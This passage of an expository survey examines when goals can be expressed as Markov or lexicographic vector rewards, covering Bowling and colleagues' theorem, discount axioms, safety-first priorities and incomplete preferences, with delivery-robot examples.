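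Lazzati and Metelli therefore take the reward as known and learn the attitude to risk separately, as a utility function of the total reward. Several utility functions usually fit the same behaviour, but observing a person in more than one environment narrows them down. *Preference Transformer* (2023) also drops the plain sum, but it trains a neural network to give each step of a clip a weight and a reward that can depend on earlier steps.

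People's stated preferences also count against the usual model, but not clearly against additivity. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues found that regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available, predicts which clip people prefer better than the sum of rewards does. One reason is that a clip stops partway, so a person may prefer whichever of two clips with the same sum ends in a more promising state. Someone with perfectly additive preferences over complete histories would do this too. The regret and sum-of-rewards models agree when actions have deterministic results and people compare complete histories with the same start and end, so testing additivity itself would require asking people about lotteries over complete histories.

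## The Markov reward theorem, 2023

Bowling and colleagues presented *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. Like Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, they added one axiom about time to the four expected utility axioms, but they removed the Markov process from the setting. An owner ranks lotteries over all finite sequences of transitions before anyone specifies an environment. They also turned each phrase of Sutton's sentence into a formal assumption, which separates the consequences of the axioms from the consequences of a particular reading of the sentence.

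### Four assumptions

The first assumption is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to a preference relation on lotteries over finite histories. The set of possible transitions is finite, and the environment's only role is to limit which lotteries a policy can produce.

The second assumption derives preferences between policies from preferences between lotteries. Let D_n(π) be the lottery over n-step histories that policy π produces in a given environment. Then π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if there is some step N such that

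D_n(π₁) ≽ D_n(π₂) for every n ≥ N.

A robot that starts with a long detour to a faster road may be behind for thirty steps, but the ranking depends only on how the policies compare from some point onwards. As with the overtaking criterion, two policies may remain unranked if they keep overtaking each other, even when the owner can rank every pair of lotteries.

The third assumption interprets the "cumulative sum" of rewards. It uses the transition-dependent discount that White had proposed, so there is a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) from 0 to 1 for every transition t. The n-step value of a policy, V_n(π), is the expected value of

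r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + ...

up to the nth reward. Policies again compare by what eventually happens, so π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if V_n(π₁) ≥ V_n(π₂) from some step onwards.

The fourth assumption takes "well thought of" to mean that, for any preference relation, some r and γ rank policies the same way. This is false in general, because no reward can reproduce a cyclic preference. The theorem identifies preference relations for which it is true.

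### Measuring strength of preference with lotteries

The new axiom concerns how much an owner prefers one lottery to another. Bowling and colleagues infer this from her choices between mixtures of lotteries, even though a ranking seems to give only the order of her preferences.

Suppose she prefers A to B as strongly as she prefers C to D. Then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), which rearranges to u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Halving both sides makes each the expected utility of a lottery. She must therefore be indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, a condition that can be stated using only her preferences, without utility.

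If her first preference is α times as strong as her second, the same steps give u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C). Dividing by 1 + α makes the weights on each side add up to 1:

1/(1+α) A + α/(1+α) D ~ 1/(1+α) B + α/(1+α) C.

Now compare her preference between t·A and t·B with her preference between A and B. *Temporal γ-indifference* requires the first to be γ(t) times as strong as the second. For every transition t and all lotteries A and B,

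1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A,

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose the robot's reward is 5 for a delivery and 0 for a wait, with a discount of 0.9. If t is a wait, A is a delivery and B is the empty history, the weights are about 53% and 47%. The axiom then requires the owner to be indifferent between a 53% chance of "wait, deliver" and a 47% chance of "deliver", where the remaining probability in each lottery goes to a history worth nothing to her. Both lotteries have an expected utility of about 2.37. The later delivery is worth less to her, so it needs a higher probability for the lotteries to be equal.

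If γ(t) is 1, the weights are equal. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot makes a hundred deliveries or crashes, and the robot must wait one step first in one of the two cases. The owner doesn't mind which case includes the wait, however much she prefers the deliveries.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that a ranking satisfies the four expected utility axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if it has a utility function u, with u = 0 for the empty history, whose averages represent the ranking and which satisfies

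u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The rewards are unique up to a positive factor, and γ is the function that appears in the axiom.

For the first direction, the expected utility axioms provide u, and subtracting a constant sets the utility of the empty history ε to 0. Define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Now apply the axiom with A = h and B = ε. Taking utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

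u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Since u(ε) = 0, this is the recursion.

For the other direction, the recursion implies that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h. Any two histories g and h therefore satisfy

u(t·g) + γ(t)u(h) = u(t·h) + γ(t)u(g).

Averaging extends this equation to lotteries, and dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives the axiom.

Applying the recursion n times shows that the utility of D_n(π) is V_n(π). Therefore, in every environment, the owner's ranking of policies agrees with the ranking by reward.

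The proof is short because the axiom is close to the conclusion. An owner who accepts it accepts that a number γ(t) exists and scales her preferences, and one substitution turns this into the recursion. Memorylessness contains no numbers, so deriving a multiplier from it also requires the uniqueness of utilities. For someone who values axioms as a means of persuasion, as Gilboa and colleagues do, memorylessness is the better starting point. The advantage of temporal γ-indifference is that the discount in the axiom directly determines what kind of problem the agent faces.

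### How the discount determines the kind of problem

| Discount γ(t) | What the agent maximizes | What the robot's owner cares about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every transition | Total reward | Every parcel counts equally, however late |
| The same number below 1 for every transition | Discounted reward | Earlier parcels count for more |
| 0 for transitions that end an episode, 1 for the rest | Total reward until the episode ends | Parcels before a crash count, and nothing after it does |

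The first row also covers much of what researchers want from average reward. Suppose one policy earns 2.5 per step and another earns 100 immediately and then 1.5 per step. The first policy overtakes the second after about 100 steps and stays ahead. Bowling and colleagues prove that a policy with a higher average reward always ends up ahead. They also prove that if two policies have equal averages, the one with the larger *bias*, the expected sum of the differences between each reward and the long-run average, ends up ahead. A robot that delivers one parcel worth 5 and then waits forever has a bias of 5, and one that never delivers has a bias of 0, so the robot that delivers is better. An owner who cared only about the long-run average would be indifferent between them, so her goal is not quite the one in the first row.

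In the third row, the first discount of 0 cancels everything after it, including all later episodes. This does no harm if every episode starts under the same conditions, because the best policy for the first episode is also the best for the others. But an owner who wants the most parcels over a hundred working days can't give the end of each day a discount of 0.

Constant discounting requires a single number γ to work for every transition. Shakerinava and colleagues state the axiom in this form and derive the recursion with a constant discount from it. If nothing after a crash matters to the owner, the crash has a discount of 0, and a constant discount would then have to be 0 everywhere. Bowling and colleagues note that episodic problems commonly use two values, 0 at the end and a constant elsewhere. A designer can keep the discount constant by having the environment produce steps with zero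 reward forever after a crash, but the ending is then part of the environment instead of the goal.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) adapt the fifth axiom to a related problem, in which rewards with a constant discount γ already exist but the owner cares about the expected value of some function u of the return. They ask when new rewards with a constant discount α can express her goal to an agent that keeps a running total of what it has earned. With u(0) set to 0, their version of the axiom holds exactly when u(γc) = αu(c) for every return c. If returns are never negative, the square root satisfies this with α = √γ. The cautious owner's 1 − exp(−λc) doesn't satisfy it for any γ below 1. Without discounting (γ = 1), every function satisfies it with α = 1.

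### Recovering the reward from comparisons

An owner's choices determine both r and γ. Suppose she is indifferent between one delivery for certain and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of two deliveries and a one-third chance of the empty history. If two deliveries have a utility of 3, one delivery has a utility of 2. The reward for a delivery is then 2, and the recursion for two deliveries is

3 = 2 + γ(deliver) × 2,

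so γ(deliver) = 0.5. If two deliveries had a utility of 1 instead, the reward would be 2/3, but the discount would still be 0.5.

Bowling and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It sorts the empty history, each transition on its own and each transition taken twice in a row, then uses binary search to find each history's break-even probability against the best and worst of them. With ten possible transitions, there are 21 histories to sort. Ten questions narrow each break-even probability to about one part in a thousand, and at that precision the owner answers fewer than 300 questions in all.

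These comparisons can't determine the discount for a transition with a reward of 0. If a wait is worth nothing, two waits are also worth nothing, whatever the discount. The owner has to compare a history in which something of value follows the wait. If "wait, deliver" has a utility of 1.8 and "deliver" has a utility of 2, then γ(wait) is 0.9.

The algorithm also assumes that her ranking satisfies the axioms, which one more question can test. The recursion gives three deliveries a utility of 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, so she should be indifferent between two deliveries for certain and a lottery with a six-sevenths chance of three deliveries and a one-seventh chance of none. If she isn't, her ranking violates at least one axiom, and the recovered numbers don't represent her ranking.

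The empty history fixes the zero point, so adding a constant to every reward can change how histories of different lengths rank. The rewards are therefore unique only up to multiplication by a positive factor.

The ranking of policies is less sensitive to such a change. The second assumption applies only to comparisons between histories of the same length, and with a constant discount, adding a constant to every reward changes the n-step value of every policy by the same amount. The zero point affects the ranking only when discounts vary. For example, suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 at every step, and the exit has a discount of 0. If the designer added 2 to every reward, the agent would do best never to leave.

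### The two ends of the discount's range

The upper limit of 1 on the discount is part of the axiom. The proof works the same way for any nonnegative γ(t), and values would stay finite without the limit because V_n has only n terms.

Stated without numbers, the limit requires that whenever A ≽ B, the owner finds an even chance of t·B or A at least as good as an even chance of t·A or B, so putting a transition first never strengthens a preference. This resembles the time perspective of Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson, except that here preferences over lotteries have already fixed the utility scale. The condition therefore excludes some goals people really have, such as that of the cautious owner who might pay a fine.

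At the other end, a discount of 0 reduces the axiom to t·A ~ t·B, so nothing after t matters. Bowling and colleagues state that, given the expected utility axioms, their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number. However, one direction of their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive, and the equivalence fails at 0. Suppose a crash has a discount of 0 and the owner prefers a delivery to a wait. Under memorylessness, she must rank "crash, deliver" above "crash, wait", but under temporal γ-indifference the two are equally good.

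Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh could avoid this problem by excluding continuations after a crash from the process, but Bowling and colleagues rank every sequence of transitions, so they need the 0.

The 2025 version of memorylessness repairs the equivalence. Shakerinava and colleagues require each event either to preserve every comparison between the lotteries that follow it or to make all those lotteries equally good. They call the second kind of event *terminal* and prove that an event is terminal exactly when its multiplier is 0. An owner who stops caring about deliveries after a fault but still minds a crash violates both this version and temporal γ-indifference.

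### Two earlier counterexamples

Abel and colleagues illustrated the limits of Markov reward with two examples, each with two states and two actions. Bowling and colleagues trace one failure to an assumption and the other to an axiom.

In what Bowling and colleagues call the *steady-state* case, the agent starts in the left state and never reaches the right one. The only acceptable policy takes the second action in the left state and the first action in the right state. No reward can make this policy better than the one that takes the second action in both states, because the two always produce the same histories.

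This goal conflicts with the second assumption. If D_n(π₁) and D_n(π₂) are the same lottery for every n, the owner can't strictly prefer one policy to the other. The assumption seems reasonable as long as the right state is impossible to reach. An owner may care what her robot would do if a child ran into the road, even if no child ever does. But if there is any chance that a child will, the two policies produce different lotteries over sufficiently long histories, and the assumption allows her to prefer one.

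In the *entailment* case, the agent must choose different actions in the two states. The owner who wants her robot to use the main road on exactly one of its two daily trips has a goal of this kind. Let A be an evening trip by the side road and B an evening trip by the main road. After a morning trip by the main road, she prefers A. Under the fifth axiom,

u(main·A) − u(main·B) = γ(main)(u(A) − u(B)).

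The left side is positive, so u(A) must be greater than u(B). Bowling and colleagues stop at the equivalent step. There is no contradiction yet, because an owner who always preferred the side road in the evening would give the same answer.

The contradiction appears when the robot takes the side road in the morning. The owner now prefers B, so

u(side·A) − u(side·B) = γ(side)(u(A) − u(B))

must be negative, and u(A) must be less than u(B). No discounts from 0 to 1 can satisfy both requirements, because neither discount can be negative.

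The conflict disappears if the description of the evening trip also records which road the robot took in the morning. The owner can then give a reward of 1 to an evening trip by the other road. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up in which Abel and colleagues showed that a simple procedure for constructing states handles this example.

After the repair, the owner must also rank sequences that can't happen, such as a morning on the main road followed by an evening whose record shows the side road, because the theory requires a ranking of every sequence of transitions. Bowling and colleagues suggest a variant of the fifth axiom that applies only to sequences the record can produce, but they don't develop it.

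### Subjective and objective goals

So far, the owner's histories have consisted of the agent's own observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues call this the case of *subjective goals*, in which the agent can compute the reward from what it observes. With *objective goals*, a designer holds the preferences and has her own observations. The theorem still applies if the designer's observations replace the agent's transitions.

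To communicate the goal to the agent, the designer could send it two numbers at each step, a reward and a discount. Bowling and colleagues instead have her multiply each reward by all the earlier discounts before sending it, so the agent receives one number and maximizes the plain sum. This preserves the usual interface and fits Sutton's phrase "a received scalar signal", though they accept that sending two numbers might also be a plausible interpretation.

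The agent's task is harder if the designer discounts rewards before sending them. With a reward of 5 and a discount of 0.9, the designer sends 5 for a delivery on the first step, 4.5 on the second and about 0.03 on the fiftieth. The agent receives a non-Markov signal even though the designer's reward is Markov, because the signal depends on everything that has happened since the start.

The best behaviour doesn't change as long as no discount is 0, since at any moment the earlier discounts multiply all future rewards by the same positive number. After a discount of 0, every reward the agent receives is 0. Even when no discount is 0, the agent can't directly apply what it learned about a delivery on the first step to a delivery on the fiftieth. It can count its steps and undo the discounting if it knows that the discount is always 0.9, but it may be unable to if the discounts depend on something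 only the designer sees.

### In what sense the hypothesis is settled

The word "settling" in the title refers to a list of requirements. Anyone who uses a Markov reward to represent their ranking of lotteries over histories commits to all five axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues conclude that researchers should know what they give up by expressing a goal as a reward, and should remain open to other ways of expressing it. The theorem doesn't establish that anyone's goals satisfy the axioms, or that an agent can learn to maximize the resulting reward.

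The result also depends on the four assumptions, and others are possible. Abel, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Ho describe the rule of eventual preference as "just one choice" and leave other axioms for goals as an open question. Under average overtaking, for example, an owner could use the same rewards to rank some policies that the rule of eventual preference leaves unranked.

Under the four assumptions, the five axioms are sufficient for the hypothesis to hold for Markov rewards, because they make the two rankings of policies agree. The axioms are not all necessary, although Bowling and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds if and only if they do. Suppose an owner ranks histories of equal length by their expected total reward but has no view on whether a ten-step history is better than a twenty-step one. She violates completeness, so no utility function represents her whole ranking.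 Her ranking of policies still matches the ranking by reward exactly, because the second assumption involves no comparison between histories of different lengths.

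## Goals that violate continuity: absolute priorities and vector rewards

An owner with several aims may still use a scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues describe an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. If its owner would accept a slightly higher risk of an accident for a large enough saving in time, a single reward can represent both aims. Continuity fails when no gain in a lower-priority aim can make up for even a small loss in a higher-priority one.

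Suppose the delivery robot's owner refuses to risk a death for faster delivery. The robot can deliver in 10 minutes by crossing a busy road or in 30 minutes by a footpath. She prefers the fast delivery to the slow one, and the slow one to a fatal accident. Continuity therefore requires a break-even probability p, at which a lottery that gives the fast delivery with probability p and the accident otherwise is exactly as good as the slow delivery. If p is below 1, even at 0.999999, the lottery carries some risk of a death, so she prefers the slow delivery. If p is 1, she prefers the lottery. She is not indifferent at any value of p, so no break-even probability exists and her preferences violate continuity.

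The higher aim can also be something less serious than life and death. Shakerinava and colleagues mention goals that put achieving something first and saving time second. If the owner wants above all to maximize the chance that the parcel arrives, the same argument works with a lost parcel in place of the accident.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, recall a common example with three outcomes: an extra dollar, a comfortable status quo and death by torture. Many writers think a rational person may prefer the status quo to any gamble between the extra dollar and death by torture, however small the chance of death. On this view, continuity is a technical condition that simplifies the mathematics, not a requirement of rationality.

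### Hausner's theorem

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that, without assuming continuity, one can represent any complete, transitive and independent ranking of lotteries by assigning each outcome a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single utility. To compare two lotteries, one averages each entry separately and then compares the averages *lexicographically*, using each later entry only to break ties in the earlier ones. Conversely, every ranking of this kind satisfies the three axioms. Hausner and Wendel (1952) had supplied the underlying mathematics in *Ordered vector spaces*.

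The robot's owner can set the first entry to −1 for a death and the second to minus the delivery time. The fast delivery is then (0, −10), the slow one is (0, −30) and the accident is (−1, 0). A fast delivery with a one-in-a-million risk of death averages about (−0.000001, −10), which is worse than (0, −30) because its first entry is lower.

The entries reflect differences in how much is at stake. McCarthy and colleagues place one difference between outcomes on a higher level than another if even a tiny chance of the first outweighs a near-certainty of the second. For this owner, the difference between life and death is on a higher level than the difference between 10 and 30 minutes. Two differences are on the same level if neither outweighs the other in this way. Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives the hierarchy directly from comparisons between preference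 intervals.

Vector utilities are less unique than scalar ones, because one can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one without changing the ranking. Yutaka Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, describes a gambler who prefers higher average winnings and, when the averages tie, a smaller variance. If x is the amount won, the entries x and −x² represent this ranking, and so do x and −(x − 100)². The two second entries differ only by 200x and a constant, and the average of 200x is the same for any two gambles that tie on the first entry. In general, one can multiply the vector by any *lower-triangular* matrix (one with zeros above its diagonal) whose diagonal entries are positive, and add any constant vector.

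### Vector rewards and matrix discounts

Shakerinava and colleagues combined Hausner's theorem with their 2025 version of memorylessness. The argument for the affine recursion carries over, except that the permitted rescalings now use matrices instead of single multipliers. The result is

u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(h).

Here the reward r(t) is a vector, and the discount Γ(t) is a lower-triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries. If t is terminal, so that nothing after it matters, Γ(t) is the zero matrix. Shakerinava and colleagues call a process with such rewards a *lexicographic Markov decision process*. Earlier work had usually assumed that Γ is diagonal, so that each aim has its own reward and discount. The entries below the diagonal let the future value of a higher-priority aim affect the present value of a lower-priority one.

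### The safety-first axiom

Hausner's theorem doesn't say how many entries a goal needs. Shakerinava and colleagues propose an axiom that leads to exactly two. Let X be an unsafe outcome, and call an outcome safe if it isn't exactly as bad as X. *Safety first* requires that, for all lotteries A and B over safe outcomes and every probability p greater than 0,

B ≻ pX + (1 − p)A.

Any outcome without the risk is better than any outcome with it, however good or bad the two outcomes are otherwise. Continuity still holds for lotteries over safe outcomes. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* contains a similar theorem about preferences that are continuous on only part of the set of lotteries.

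Under this axiom, an owner always compares the chances of safety first. Suppose one lottery gives a 90% chance of A and another an 80% chance of B, with X otherwise in both. Independence lets us remove the shared 10% chance of X. The choice is then between A for certain and a lottery with a one-in-nine chance of X, so the owner prefers A by safety first. If both lotteries have a 90% chance of safety, independence reduces the choice to A or B.

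For histories, memorylessness then implies that an unsafe transition has a utility of (−1, 0), whatever follows it. A safe transition t that doesn't end the history follows the recursion

u(t·h) = (u₁(h), (1 + u₁(h))r(t) + γ(t)u₂(h)),

where r(t) and γ(t) are ordinary numbers. The same formula holds when a lottery replaces h. The first entry is minus the probability of an unsafe outcome, and t leaves it unchanged. In the second entry, 1 + u₁(h) is the probability that the rest of the history is safe, so the reward for t counts only if no disaster follows. In matrix form, Γ(t) has the rows (1, 0) and (r(t), γ(t)).

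Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate an absolute priority of safety over reward with a four-step problem in which leaving certain states carries a 10% risk of an unsafe outcome. From one state, the agent goes left because it is safer, giving up the high rewards on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the rewards.

Here is a smaller version with the robot. Each road crossing has a 10% chance of causing a death, each delivery has a reward of 5, and there is no discounting. The robot can cross one road and deliver one parcel, or then cross a second road and deliver another. Working backwards,

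one crossing, then a delivery: 0.9 × (0, 5) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) = (−0.1, 4.5);
a delivery before that: (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 4.5) = (−0.1, 9);
a crossing before that: 0.9 × (−0.1, 9) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) = (−0.19, 8.1).

One delivery, at (−0.1, 4.5), therefore ranks above two, at (−0.19, 8.1). If both customers lived across the same road, two deliveries would carry the same 10% risk as one, and the robot would make both.

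Under the safety-first axiom, nothing can be worse than X, so all histories that contain a death are equally bad, and a robot that has caused one death has no reason to avoid a second. The owner can fix this by dropping the axiom and using the general recursion, with a first reward entry of −1 for every death and no discounting. The robot then minimizes the expected number of deaths.

### Whether finitely many entries are enough

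Shakerinava and colleagues state their general theorem for vectors with a finite number of entries, even though histories can have any length. According to Nakamura, the vectors in Hausner's original result may be infinitely long, and are certain to be finite only if the space of lotteries has finite dimension, as it does when there are finitely many outcomes. When histories can have any length, there are infinitely many of them, so Hausner's result does not guarantee finite vectors.

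The finite version fails for an owner who gives each step absolute priority over all later ones. She first compares the chances of a delivery on step 1, then, if those tie, the chances on step 2, and so on. She counts a finished history as waiting. Her ranking is complete, transitive and independent. It is also memoryless, because putting the same transition in front of two lotteries only moves each comparison one step later.

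Let h₁ be the history "deliver", h₂ "wait, deliver", h₃ "wait, wait, deliver", and so on. She prefers any chance of h₁, with the empty history otherwise, to h₂ for certain. Suppose a vector utility represents her ranking, with zeros for the empty history. Then the first nonzero entry must come later for h₂ than for h₁. If both came in the same place, with values a for h₁ and b for h₂, she would prefer h₂ to a chance of h₁ smaller than b/a. By the same argument, the first nonzero entry of h₃ must come later still. A vector with d entries has no place left for h₍d+1₎, so no finite d is enough. Nakamura gives an exact condition for d entries to suffice, and this goal violates it for every d.

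Allowing infinite vectors doesn't fully repair the theorem. Putting a transition in front of a history moves each entry of this owner's vector down one place, so a delayed delivery gets a lower priority instead of a discounted value. The matrix for this shift has zeros on its diagonal, where the theorem requires positive numbers, and no permitted rescaling removes them.

Some rankings have no highest priority. For example, if each step outranks all earlier ones, a longer history always adds a higher priority. McCarthy and colleagues prove a more general form of Hausner's theorem that covers this case too, because it allows the levels of priority to form any ordered set.

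Such goals are extreme, and a bounded number of reward entries is enough in two narrower cases. The safety-first goal needs only two entries, however long the histories are. If temporal γ-indifference replaces memorylessness and there are finitely many transitions, every history's utility is a weighted sum of the rewards of those transitions, so the reward never needs more entries than there are transitions.

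### Which properties of optimal policies survive

An ordinary finite Markov decision process with discounting has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the same for finite lexicographic processes in which all the diagonal entries of Γ are below 1. The first reward entry alone defines an ordinary decision problem, so one can solve it and discard every action that isn't optimal. All policies that use only the remaining actions tie on the first entry, so the second entry also defines an ordinary problem, and the same step can be repeated for each later entry.

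Constrained problems maximize one reward while limiting the expected total of another. Their best policy may have to randomize and may depend on the starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference from lexicographic problems to the independence axiom, which lexicographic goals satisfy but constrained goals can violate.

Their theorem doesn't cover the safety-first recursion, whose matrices have a 1 in the top left corner. The conclusion still holds for this recursion in finite processes if every γ(t) is below 1. An agent that always chooses an action from some safest plan keeps its total risk at the minimum, so one can discard the other actions as before.

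When the first priority is to achieve something rather than avoid something, a 1 on the diagonal can leave no optimal policy. Suppose the owner wants the robot first to return to its depot eventually, and second to make deliveries, worth 1 each with a discount of 0.9. Returning after n deliveries has a utility of (1, 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ)), so one more delivery is always better. But a robot that never returns gets (0, 10), which is worse than returning at any time. A discount below 1 on the first entry would restore an optimal policy, but the robot would then return immediately, since any delay would lower its first entry.

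### Absolute priorities or a large penalty

One objection to such a goal is that the agent might never attend to its second aim. If the robot in the crossing example can also wait at home for a reward of (0, 0), it never leaves, even if each crossing causes a death only one time in a billion. When every option carries some risk, two options rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the second entry rarely affects the choice. Most people, by contrast, accept a small risk of a fatal accident whenever they drive to a shop.

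The owner could treat two risks as equal if they differ by less than some tolerance. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 algorithm by Kyle Wray and colleagues that allows slack in each objective. Applied to pairs of options, however, a tolerance can make preferences cyclic. Let the tolerance be one in a million, and consider three routes:

| Route | Deaths per million trips | Parcels delivered |
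|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 |
| C | 1.6 | 3 |

She prefers B to A and C to B for the extra parcel, but prefers A to C for safety, which violates transitivity. Measuring the slack from the safest available route avoids the cycle. But she then chooses B when all three routes are open and C when A is closed, so her choice between B and C depends on whether A is available.

Critics can also argue that a large finite penalty has the same effect. With a penalty of K for a death, waiting at home is worth 0, one delivery is worth 4.5 − 0.1K and two are worth 8.1 − 0.19K. Any K above 45 ranks these options in the same order as the vectors do. In general, suppose the risks of any two policies are either equal or differ by at least δ, and their expected rewards differ by at most M. A penalty above M/δ then always ranks the safer policy higher when their risks differ. A lower bound on the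 risks themselves isn't enough, because risks of 10% and 10.001% are both substantial but differ by only 0.001 percentage points.

Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. To contrast lexicographic objectives with scalar penalties, they draw an agent that can reach its target by going around an unsafe region or by cutting through it. The lexicographic agent goes around and the agent with a penalty cuts through, but the second result depends on the size of the penalty. If the region is square and the penalty is proportional to the distance travelled inside it, the agent will go around whenever the penalty for each unit of that distance is equivalent to more than one extra unit of path length, because going around the edge of a square is never more than twice as far as cutting across it.

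The defenders reply that the right penalty depends on an environment the designer may not know in advance. A penalty of 50 keeps the robot at home when a crossing causes a death one time in ten. If the risk is one in a hundred, crossing for one delivery is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 50 = 4.45, so the robot crosses. For any finite penalty, some risk is small enough for the robot to accept. Bowling and colleagues define goals before specifying any environment, and under that definition no scalar reward can express an absolute priority.

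This reply holds only if the owner would still refuse the smaller risk. If she would accept a one-in-a-billion risk for a delivery, she has a break-even point, and a finite penalty can represent it in every environment. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that aims nobody would trade off may be less common in practice. They suggest applications in AI control, such as making an AI system's first priority to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The objection about tiny risks is weaker here if many ways of doing the work carry exactly the same chance of escape, because the system can then use the second aim to choose between them.

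Learning an absolute priority by trial and error is also a problem, because the agent may have to take dangerous actions to discover that they are dangerous. *LexiSafe* (2026) notes that earlier lexicographic methods mostly learn through continual exploration and offer no guarantees about how much data they need. *LexiSafe* instead trains an agent in several phases on data collected beforehand, with safety ranked above reward.

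## Goals that violate completeness: values that cannot be ranked

An owner with absolute priorities can still compare any two lotteries. Completeness fails when she finds neither of two options at least as good as the other. Suppose the delivery robot can spend the day with its cameras off or on. With them off, it films nobody but knocks over a cyclist. With them on, it hurts nobody but records every front door on its route. The owner cares about both privacy and safety, and she prefers neither history. She may consider them equally good, or she may have no ranking of them.

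### The small-improvement test

In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes these two cases with an example about dessert. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier than before, but you still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. The plain pie and the sorbet can't have been equally tasty, because improving one of two equally good things makes it better than the other.

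Let A be the day with the cameras off and B the day with them on. Let A+ be the same as A, except that the robot also deletes some old footage. Suppose the owner prefers A+ to A, but prefers neither A nor B to the other. If she were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require her to prefer A+ to B. If she doesn't, she has no ranking of A and B, and her preferences violate completeness.

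Some philosophers doubt that the test shows this much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry describes two of their explanations. One is that the options are ranked but the person doesn't know how. The other is that "at least as good as" is vague, as "bald" is, so it is indeterminate which ranking holds. Chang replies to the first that you are the authority on what tastes better to you. This reply is weaker for the robot's owner, who could be mistaken about how much harm the recordings will do. If she just doesn't know her ranking, the ranking may be complete, but she still can't tell a designer which reward to use.

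Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that such options can be comparable through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". She suggests Mozart and Michelangelo as an example when compared on creativity. Completeness still fails, because if two options are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other.

### The objection in "Three Dogmas"

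In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues object to the reward hypothesis because it assumes completeness. They suggest that happiness and justice may be incomparable, and that a walk on the beach and a breakfast may be incommensurable because no single "currency" measures both. They argue that anyone who expresses a goal as a reward must reject both possibilities.

Reward excludes both options that cannot be ranked and options that are incommensurable, but completeness alone excludes only the first. As Chang uses the term, two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures their value, and people can often rank such things anyway. A lifetime achievement contributes more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, even if no unit measures both contributions. Someone who ranks everything in this way satisfies completeness. The four expected utility axioms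 together exclude incommensurability, because break-even probabilities supply the missing unit. Someone could therefore accept that she can rank all her options and still reject reward, by denying that she has any break-even probabilities.

### Several utilities instead of one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that a person may not always be able to decide which of two options she prefers. They thought a theory without completeness would need "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop one. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) built a theory around a single utility function u, with u(A) > u(B) whenever a person prefers A to B and u(A) = u(B) whenever she is indifferent. Aumann (1964) later reported that one of the theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the ranking, or under a stronger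 continuity assumption.

Such a utility function can't show where the gaps are. It must give A+ and B some numbers, and if A+ gets the higher one, nothing distinguishes this from a real preference. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, solved this problem with a set of utility functions U. A transitive ranking that satisfies independence and a suitable form of continuity has such a set, with

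A ≽ B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U.

The person ranks two lotteries only if every member of the set ranks them the same way.

The theorem applies when the set of outcomes is compact. Any finite set is compact, such as the set of all histories of up to 20 steps. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends the approach to more general sets of outcomes.

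Suppose the owner has two utilities, one for privacy and one for safety:

| History | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: cameras off | 10 | 2 |
| A+: cameras off, old footage deleted | 11 | 2 |
| B: cameras on | 2 | 10 |
| C: cameras on half the time | 5 | 5 |

She now compares three lotteries: A for certain, C for certain, and a coin toss between A and B. The coin toss averages 6 for privacy and 6 for safety, so she prefers it to C. She cannot rank A against either C or the coin toss, because A is better for privacy but worse for safety.

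Continuity also needs a different form when some options can't be ranked. Suppose a perfect day is worth (20, 20) and a terrible one (0, 0), and compare B with a lottery that gives the perfect day with probability p and the terrible one otherwise. She prefers B when p is below 10% and the lottery when p is above 50%. Between these values she can't rank the two, and she isn't indifferent at any p, so there is no break-even probability. Instead of requiring one, Dubra and colleagues require that a preference that holds at every step of a converging sequence of lotteries also hold in the limit.

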